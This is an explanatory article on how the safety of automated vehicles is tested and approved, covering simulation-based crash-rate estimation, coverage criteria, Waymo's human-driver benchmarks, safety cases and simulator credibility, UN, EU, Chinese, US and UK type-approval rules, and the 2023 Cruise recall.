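The weights also affect what engineers should fix first. Halving the collision rate in cut-ins would prevent one collision per 100,000 km, ten times as many as halving the rate for pedestrians. But severity can reverse the order. If 30% of pedestrian collisions and only 2% of cut-in collisions cause a serious injury, pedestrian collisions cause serious injuries more often (0.06 against 0.04 per 100,000 km).

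The weights are hard to estimate. Dart-outs are rare, so a team may have seen only a handful in its road data. If the true rate is one per 20,000 km, the total rises from 2.2 to 3.0. Crash statistics can't simply replace exposure data. The real-world mix of crash types that Peng and colleagues used as a guide reflects both how often human drivers meet each situation and how badly they handle it.

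The car's own driving also affects how often it encounters risky situations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give the example of a car that lingers in another driver's blind spot and so gets cut off more often. A test that starts with the cut-in can't detect this habit.

The risk estimate should also include crashes in ordinary driving, which a library of dangerous scenarios would miss. The same paper cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. In the invented example, one crash per 50,000 km of uneventful driving would add 2 collisions per 100,000 km, as many as all the cut-ins.

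*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring what fraction of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a car, without weighting scenarios by how likely they are. This avoids the need to collect large amounts of traffic data. But as the paper explains, a crash rate is the same measure with each scenario weighted by its probability. A car with a smaller dangerous fraction could therefore still crash more often than another car if its dangerous scenarios are more common.

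### Making rare events common without distorting the estimate

Simulating complete traffic accounts for ordinary driving and the car's own habits, but crashes are then so rare that most of the computing is wasted. Importance sampling, a statistical method, makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the risk estimate for the increase.

Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 runs, and the car under test crashes in 20% of those cases. The true crash rate is 1 in 50,000 runs, so a team would need about a million runs to see 20 crashes. If the team instead makes the neighbour cut in sharply in one of every ten runs, 1,000 runs will produce about 100 sharp cut-ins and 20 crashes. Because sharp cut-ins are 1,000 times too common in these runs, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, which is again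 1 in 50,000, from a thousandth as many runs.

In general, if p(x) is the probability of a run x in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic, the estimate from n runs is:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ 1(crash in xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here 1(crash in xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The altered traffic must still allow every kind of crash that can happen in the natural traffic, because weighting the runs can't account for crashes that never occur in them.

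A run involves many decisions by many vehicles, and its weight is the product of the weights for all these decisions. If each of 100 decisions raises or lowers the weight by 5%, the run's weight can be anywhere from 0.006 to 131. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate and make it useless.

Feng, Sun and colleagues deal with this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023) by letting nearly all the simulated vehicles drive naturally nearly all the time. A neural network decides when one of them should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. Its reward is higher when the final risk estimate varies less, so it learns to cause the crashes that make the estimate precise.

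In the team's comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train such a network, because normal traffic contains almost no information about crashes. The "dense" method removes the harmless moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together. In one experiment it discarded 99.3% of all time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes where the ordinary method made no progress.

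For a two-lane motorway, the team calculated how many 400-metre drives it would take to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. In natural traffic it would take 190 million, because that precision requires about 30 crashes and there is one crash per 6.3 million drives. With the altered traffic, it took 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. On other simulated motorways and at a roundabout, the altered traffic made the estimate about 900 to 2,400 times faster.

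The team also drove a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks with virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. Natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on either track, so the trained traffic reduced the number by a factor of over 100,000. All these figures compare numbers of tests and leave out the computing needed to train the traffic. That computing matters less if a team can reuse the traffic for other driving systems, and in the experiments it worked for a second system without retraining.

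Feng and colleagues checked the method by running 234 million drives in natural traffic and 3.15 million in altered traffic. The weighted crash rates agreed within the precision of the estimates, as did the types of crash and the speeds at impact. This is good evidence that altering the traffic to speed up testing doesn't distort the result.

The "natural traffic" in Feng and colleagues' test is itself a simulation based on recordings of real driving. They call their estimate unbiased in the sense that its expected value equals the crash rate in that simulation. If the simulated drivers make sharp cut-ins half as often as real ones, the accelerated test will reproduce that error. The team also varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, so the estimated crash rate doesn't include crashes caused by fog or low sun.

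Small choices in the traffic model can greatly change the estimated crash rate. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares two ways of modelling how much drivers deviate from their expected behaviour. With a normal distribution (a bell curve), which makes extreme deviations very rare, simulated traffic crashed significantly less often than real traffic. A power law allows more extreme deviations, and its crash rates didn't differ significantly from the real ones for either human-driven or automated vehicles. An accelerated test based on the normal distribution would therefore have given a precise estimate that was too low.

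In their 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Feng's, propose turning the method into a test for independent assessors. The car first has to pass something like a driving test, with known situations at several levels of risk. It then drives in accelerated traffic, which yields a crash rate and may reveal failures nobody had thought of. Crashes between other vehicles can count too, for example when the car brakes hard and causes a collision behind it. The assessor doesn't need access to the car's software, which is an advantage if companies won't share it, but does need a traffic model for every area where the car will operate.

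### Coverage and the ten billion miles

A weighted sum contains only the situations on the team's list. Coverage is the share of the relevant situations that the tests have included, and a coverage criterion is a rule for deciding when that share is large enough. For ordinary software, a tester might require that the tests run every branch of the program at least once. (Even then, a branch can work with one input and fail with another.)

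Unlike the branches in a program, the situations a vehicle can meet on the road don't come as a ready-made list. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes coverage criteria based on scenarios, on situations inside and outside the vehicle, and on the system's requirements. Each requires someone to define the full set of items to cover first.

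Many different scenarios can also test the same thing. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) compares the angles between vehicles at the most dangerous moment, because scenarios with different starting speeds and positions may look nearly identical at that point. This prevents a team from counting the same conflict many times, but it doesn't reveal types of conflict missing from the simulation.

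Statistics can help a little with missing scenario types. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) describes an approach that treats each recorded scenario as a draw from an urn. If a category makes up 0.1% of all scenarios, the zero-failure formula shows that a team needs about 3,000 independent recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the team has to assume how rare the rarest important category is, and some fatal situations are far rarer than 0.1%.

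Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007 and a co-author of the critical configuration tests described earlier, thinks this gap undermines the industry's safety claims. Xiao (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), asked him in October about American companies that advertise 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He replied that such figures are technically meaningless. Companies would have to relate the simulated miles to real ones and state the weather, the roads and the vehicle's configuration. More fundamentally, he said, engineers need a criterion that shows they have covered all possible dangerous situations, and nobody has one for self-driving cars. Without it, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. (Sifakis has been an adviser to Caocao, a Chinese company with robotaxi plans of its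 own, since June.)

Simulated mileage alone is a poor measure of real-world risk. A billion simulated miles on empty roads don't test how a car handles pedestrians, and a company can add miles by rerunning the same recorded drives with each new version of its software.

But a safety claim can also rest on a fair sample of real driving, without a coverage criterion. The RAND calculation doesn't list any dangerous situations, because such a sample includes them at their natural frequency. Ten billion miles is about 36 times the RAND figure. If those miles were a fair sample of real traffic, accurately simulated and driven by one version of the software, they would be very strong evidence of a low fatality rate. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) mentions failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour for critical systems. Showing such a rate takes about 300 million failure-free hours,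 or 7.5 billion miles at 25 mph, so ten billion miles would be enough under the same conditions. The companies lack evidence that their simulated miles resemble real ones, and this is a bigger problem than lacking a list of dangerous situations.

Sifakis's own test method targets specific traffic conflicts rather than coverage of long drives. Li and colleagues argue that safe driving depends on handling a limited number of these conflicts, at places such as junctions and merges, each involving only the vehicle ahead and one vehicle arriving from another direction. If they are right, a manageable set of tests could cover much of what needs testing. Sifakis told Xiao that a car performs about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, which engineers can verify one by one, but that they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. Testing each manoeuvre separately would miss, for example, a pedestrian who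 appears while the car is avoiding a merging truck.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that involved practitioners, included only one study on how completely end-to-end systems are tested. Practitioners found the study's approach highly relevant, but how to set a coverage target and how much coverage is achievable remained open questions.

### Comparing the car with a careful human

Another approach that doesn't need a crash rate is to run a model of a good human driver through the same scenarios and compare its performance with the automated system's. Waymo has done this for years. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that the company ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests used more than 13,000 scenarios in which somebody else does something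 surprising, such as a pedestrian jumping out of the back of a delivery truck.

The human model, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", represents a driver who is sober and always watching the right place, which makes it better than any real driver. Its reaction times come from data on real drivers. It is also given the best result from braking, swerving left and swerving right, whereas a person has to choose one. Waymo's system was required to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries, in each of 35 groups of scenarios and for vehicles and vulnerable road users overall, and Kusano and colleagues report that it did.

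Waymo says that its scenarios have no exposure weights and that the tests don't aim to estimate a crash rate. Weights aren't needed to compare two drivers if one does better in every scenario, because that driver has the lower weighted total risk whatever the weights are. But Waymo compares totals within groups of scenarios. If its system beat NIEON in ten rare scenarios and lost in five common ones, it could pass the group and still have more collisions on the road.

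The tests also cover only conflicts that other road users start. They leave out sensor failures and any further collision after the evasive manoeuvre, such as one with a car in the next lane. Waymo assesses some of these risks with other methods, including simulated driving based on recorded trips.

Waymo measured the coverage problem, although the comparison doesn't solve it. The team looked at 419 simulated collisions, based on moments when a test driver took over and another road user had started the conflict. The scenario library didn't cover 106 of them (25%), often because a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. The team added scenarios for these cases. Repeating the check on new events would show whether the uncovered share is falling, and publishing the results over time would answer Sifakis better than a mileage total.

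*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. A difference of two collisions out of 16 is small, though the system had the lower injury risk in every simulated event. The selection favours the system in one respect, because it includes only cases in which human drivers failed and so leaves out conflicts that people handle easily but a computer might not.

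In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a model called ReD (Reference Driver). NIEON mainly models when a person reacts, while ReD also models how the driver interprets the situation, deals with uncertainty about what others will do, and chooses between braking and swerving. The modeled driver can also slow down before a conflict develops. Because ReD runs automatically, Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios. The announcement gives no results comparing Waymo's own system with ReD.

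*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying research. The simulated driver predicts that others will follow the rules and accumulates "surprise" when they don't. Once the surprise passes a threshold, it searches for a new plan that avoids the collision. The team compared the model with human data in three situations: a car ahead braking suddenly, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car failing to yield at a junction. They adjusted the parameters by hand to fit the first two, then tested the model on the third without changing them. That is a fair test of whether the model generalises, but three situations, all involving another vehicle, are a narrow basis for judging thousands of situations, especially those with pedestrians.

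### Checking predictions against road crashes

Crashes on public roads can show whether a predicted collision rate was right. Suppose the team from the exposure example publishes its prediction of 2.2 collisions per 100,000 km before the fleet starts driving. If the prediction is right, the fleet should have about 22 collisions over a million kilometres, though chance would usually make the count vary between 13 and 32. A count of 45 would mean the prediction was too low.

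The team should also compare predicted and actual collisions by type. It predicted 20 from cut-ins and 2 from pedestrians. If the fleet has 10 cut-in collisions and 12 pedestrian collisions, the total matches the prediction but the number for each type is wrong. The pedestrian error is more worrying, and the team would need to find out whether people darted out more often than expected or the car handled them worse than in the simulator.

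For a fair comparison between simulated and real driving, the software, the roads and the definition of a collision have to match. The definition is hard to match because a simulator registers every contact, while people don't report every minor crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries may be missing from the official US figures. Deaths are too rare in a small fleet to check predictions against, so a team has to check the model on more frequent, less serious events and hope that it is equally accurate for the serious ones.

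A team can run part of this test on its traffic model before any self-driving car is on the road, by simulating human drivers and checking whether they crash as often as real ones, much as the power-law study did. A match is encouraging, but people may treat a driverless car differently, for example by cutting in front of it because they expect it to brake.

Waymo's published check of its collision-avoidance simulations compares them with test-track results instead of road crashes. Before launching each new driverless service, the company repeats about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a track with soft dummies. It requires at least as many collisions in the simulator as on the track, so that the simulator errs on the side of caution. This checks whether the simulator correctly predicts collisions with the dummies, but it can't check a predicted crash rate because these tests don't produce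 one.

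## Using simulation in safety cases and type approval

A company can decide whether a simulator is good enough for finding bugs, but to put a driverless car on the road, it often has to convince an outside assessor too. In countries with type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it, and new rules make a safety case part of the application. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market.

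### A safety case for one cut-in

Suppose a team wants to show that its car can handle another vehicle cutting in on a motorway. With invented numbers, this part of the safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** On a dry motorway in daylight, the car doesn't hit a vehicle that cuts in at least 16 metres ahead, drives up to 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower and then holds its speed.
- **Argument:** Larger gaps and smaller speed differences are easier, so a car that passes the hardest case with room to spare will pass the others.
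- **Evidence:** In 200 simulated runs of the hardest case, the gap never fell below about 2.7 metres.
- **Assumption:** The real car notices the other vehicle as early as the simulated one does, and brakes as well.

The 2.7 metres result from how the simulated car brakes. Its brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the cut-in and slow the car at 6 m/s². The gap shrinks by 5 metres before braking and by another 8.3 metres during it.

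An assessor can accept the results of all 200 runs and still reject the argument, for example because it lacks evidence about slow cut-ins. A vehicle that drifts across slowly may be harder to recognise as cutting in than one that swerves, even if it leaves a larger gap.

The claim also covers only a small part of what can go wrong on a motorway. A full safety case has many such claims, and its reader needs to see which hazard each test addresses. For this purpose, *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2026) links simulated scenarios to the hazards and safety goals from a risk analysis.

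### Testing the assumption about the simulator

A credibility assessment examines whether the simulator is good enough for the claim. The team first defines the scope of the simulator's use, here dry roads, daylight, speed differences of up to 10 m/s and braking in a straight line. A simulator with a poor model of rain could still be adequate for this scope. If the car might swerve instead of braking, the scope also has to include how its tyres behave in a swerve.

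Model management means tracking what produced each result. The team records the versions of the simulator, the brake model and the driving software, where the input data came from, and who was qualified to change them. An assessor should be able to find out, for example, whether the brake data came from a prototype with different tyres.

In verification, the team checks that the program calculates what its designers intended, which doesn't require a real car. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by half a metre in each simulation step of 0.05 seconds, so the team could halve the step and see whether the remaining gap changes. Verification should also catch coding errors such as the one in Bench2Drive's comfort score, which compared degrees with radians.

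Validation compares the simulator with physical measurements. Suppose the real car's brakes take effect after 0.7 seconds on average, instead of the 0.5 seconds simulated. The car then needs 15.3 metres to stop, which leaves only 0.7 metres to spare. It still passes, so comparing only the verdicts would show that the simulator and the car agree, and would miss the loss of most of the safety margin. The team should correct the brake model and repeat the simulated tests.

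The physical tests may not cover every condition in the claim. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical results and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios used for validation. For instance, if the track is too short to test speed differences above 7 m/s, the team has to explain why the brake model should still be accurate at 10 m/s.

The last step is to work out how much the remaining uncertainty matters. Suppose the measured delay varies between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, and the braking between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s². In the worst combination, the car travels 8 metres before braking and 9.1 metres while braking, or 17.1 metres in total. This exceeds the claimed 16 metres, even though a car with average delay and braking would stop within that distance.

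The team could improve the brakes or change the claim to 18 metres. Changing the claim is cheaper, but other drivers will still cut in at 16 metres, so the safety case has to cover those cut-ins elsewhere.

A simulator needs to be checked as a whole as well as part by part. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for assessing credibility, including a NASA standard and the EU's rules, and finds that all five were designed for standalone models. A camera model and a brake model might each pass because they are accurate to within 0.1 seconds. If both errors are in the same direction, they can add up to 0.2 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car then loses 2 metres, which is almost the whole margin in the original simulation.

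Even with a credible simulator, some tests with a physical vehicle will always be required, according to guidance from the University of York. The guidance explains that simulation can show how a system reacts to conditions known to cause trouble, but is less suited to showing that the system can cope with unknown ones.

### The UN rules and their three kinds of test

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum where countries agree on common vehicle rules. In June 2026 the forum approved two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is a global technical regulation (GTR). Twelve parties, including China, the EU, the UK and the US, established it by consensus vote on 24 June, according to UNECE's *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). Each country then has to write the regulation into its own law.

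The other is UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. A United Nations notice (2026) gives these countries six months from 30 July to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of them object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new framework to enter into force in about a month, but that timing doesn't apply to Regulation 185.

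The rules require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles after launch. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a Japanese representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass marks.

The rules require manufacturers to combine virtual tests, track tests and real-world driving, which UNECE calls a multi-pillar approach. Simulation therefore can't entirely replace the other two, but it can supply much of the evidence for situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors check whether the combined coverage of all three is enough to support the safety case.

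Manufacturers must also explain how they chose their scenarios, and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to judge that the tests cover the operational design domain reasonably well. This makes coverage part of the approval, but the paragraphs Foretellix quotes don't set a required level or supply the general criterion that Sifakis says is missing. Two manufacturers could set different targets and each meet its own, so a lot depends on how critically the assessor examines those targets.

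Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, also writes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but none of the paragraphs it quotes rules out mileage as evidence.

*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London of the simulator company rFpro, describes what the draft global regulation requires for validation. Manufacturers have to document the simulator's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft requires quality in proportion to the risk and sets no minimum level of realism.

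For the motorway cut-in, a simple simulator might be enough to choose which gaps to test, but the final claim would need a validated one. Under Regulation 185, the approval authority is responsible for checking that each simulator is adequate for its use. Who checks this under the global regulation depends on how each country adopts it.

### The EU's type approval

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. Manufacturers can include simulation results in their documentation, which supplements the regulation's tests but doesn't replace them.

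That documentation must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The cut-in claim can't show this by itself, because it includes no comparison with human drivers and nothing about how often cut-ins happen.

The approval authority, or a technical service that tests vehicles on its behalf, assesses the evidence, including the credibility of the virtual tests. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, has written technical guidance on how to do this. However, *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes the EU requirements as general and qualitative, and aimed at certification more than scientific rigour. One authority could therefore accept a simulator that another would reject.

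The EU's small-series scheme also limits each manufacturer to registering 1,500 of these vehicles per type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

In return, it added specific tests. In one, testers block the car's path with an object the size of the smallest person the system can detect, for example behind a bend or at the bottom of a ramp. The car must stop, then continue once the object is gone. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can ask for extra scenarios. Testers can check much of this physically because the car drives slowly in a restricted area. Physical testing would be far harder for a robotaxi that drives all over a city.

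### China, the United States and the United Kingdom

Xiao reports that China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), China's representative told a UNECE meeting in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

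Simulation therefore probably counts in China alongside track and road tests, and manufacturers probably have to validate it. But because of the added detail, a manufacturer can't assume that a credibility assessment written for a European authority will satisfy a Chinese one.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a driving system before sale. A company may use as much simulation as it likes without having a federal assessor check the simulator first. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) describes virtual tests as a supplement to physical ones, but this advice from a research organisation is not legally binding.

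The US vote for the global regulation doesn't change this immediately. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process to adopt all or part of the regulation, and can notify the forum if it cannot. For now, federal oversight comes mainly after launch, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

Sifakis told Xiao that the American approach, in which companies publish their own statistics, provides no clear rules for proving safety. He expects China's rules and compliance tests to be an advantage in the long run, even if they slow the technology down.

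The UK also voted for the global regulation. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national authorisation scheme and requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't specify how much of the evidence may come from simulation or how to validate a simulator. Those details are left to the regulations and guidance under the Act, and to the officials who decide each authorisation.

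### What ISO 34502 and UL 4600 add

Laws like these leave a lot of the method to the manufacturer, and technical standards fill some of the gap. ISO 34502 describes a process for scenario-based evaluation, from identifying risk factors to building scenarios and judging the results against a stated safety criterion. In the motorway example, a team following the standard would be expected to explain why it chose 16 metres and 10 m/s, and its case would be weak if it chose those limits because its car passed them.

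UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, covers the whole safety case. It lists many topics that the case should address but doesn't set pass marks or a required number of test miles. Companies should also keep checking their assumptions after launch. For example, a company that assumes in its safety case that the brakes take effect within 0.8 seconds could measure the delay across its fleet and reopen the claim if worn brakes take longer.

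### When the software changes

Evidence from a simulated test applies to the software version that was tested. The EU regulation provides for an identification number for the software relevant to the approval, so that an authority can tell which version it approved.

If engineers change only the planner, the brake measurements are still valid, but they have to repeat the simulated cut-ins. They may also have to validate the simulator again. Suppose the old planner always braked and the new one sometimes swerves into the next lane. The earlier validation covered only straight-line braking, so it doesn't show that results from simulated swerves can be trusted.

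Adding a runtime enforcer also changes the system, even if the driving model stays frozen. An enforcer that brakes earlier might prevent every cut-in collision but undermine another part of the safety case, such as the claim that the car doesn't brake hard needlessly on a busy motorway. So the team would need to repeat the ordinary drives as well as the dangerous ones.

Conversely, evidence from tests with the enforcer switched on doesn't cover situations in which the enforcer switches itself off.

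### The Cruise recall

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise attributed the dragging to its collision detection system, which had wrongly classified the impact as a side impact. The software was designed to pull over after some side impacts, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that, without the fix, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen again once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing could easily miss a collision that rare.

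Many simulated tests would have missed it too, because they end at the first collision. Chance and colleagues recommended stopping there to keep results repeatable, and the original version of CARLA removed a pedestrian as soon as a car hit them. Both choices make sense for testing whether a car avoids people, but neither lets a tester see what the car does after hitting someone.

The recall report shows that the deployed software responded wrongly and that Cruise's testing hadn't led the company to correct it in time, but it doesn't establish why. Cruise may never have simulated a person trapped under the car, in which case the remedy would be a new scenario. Its simulations may have stopped at the impact, in which case they would need to run longer. Or Cruise may have run such a test and the software may have classified the collision correctly from simulated sensor data, in which case the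 remedy would be a better model of what the sensors register when a car hits a person.
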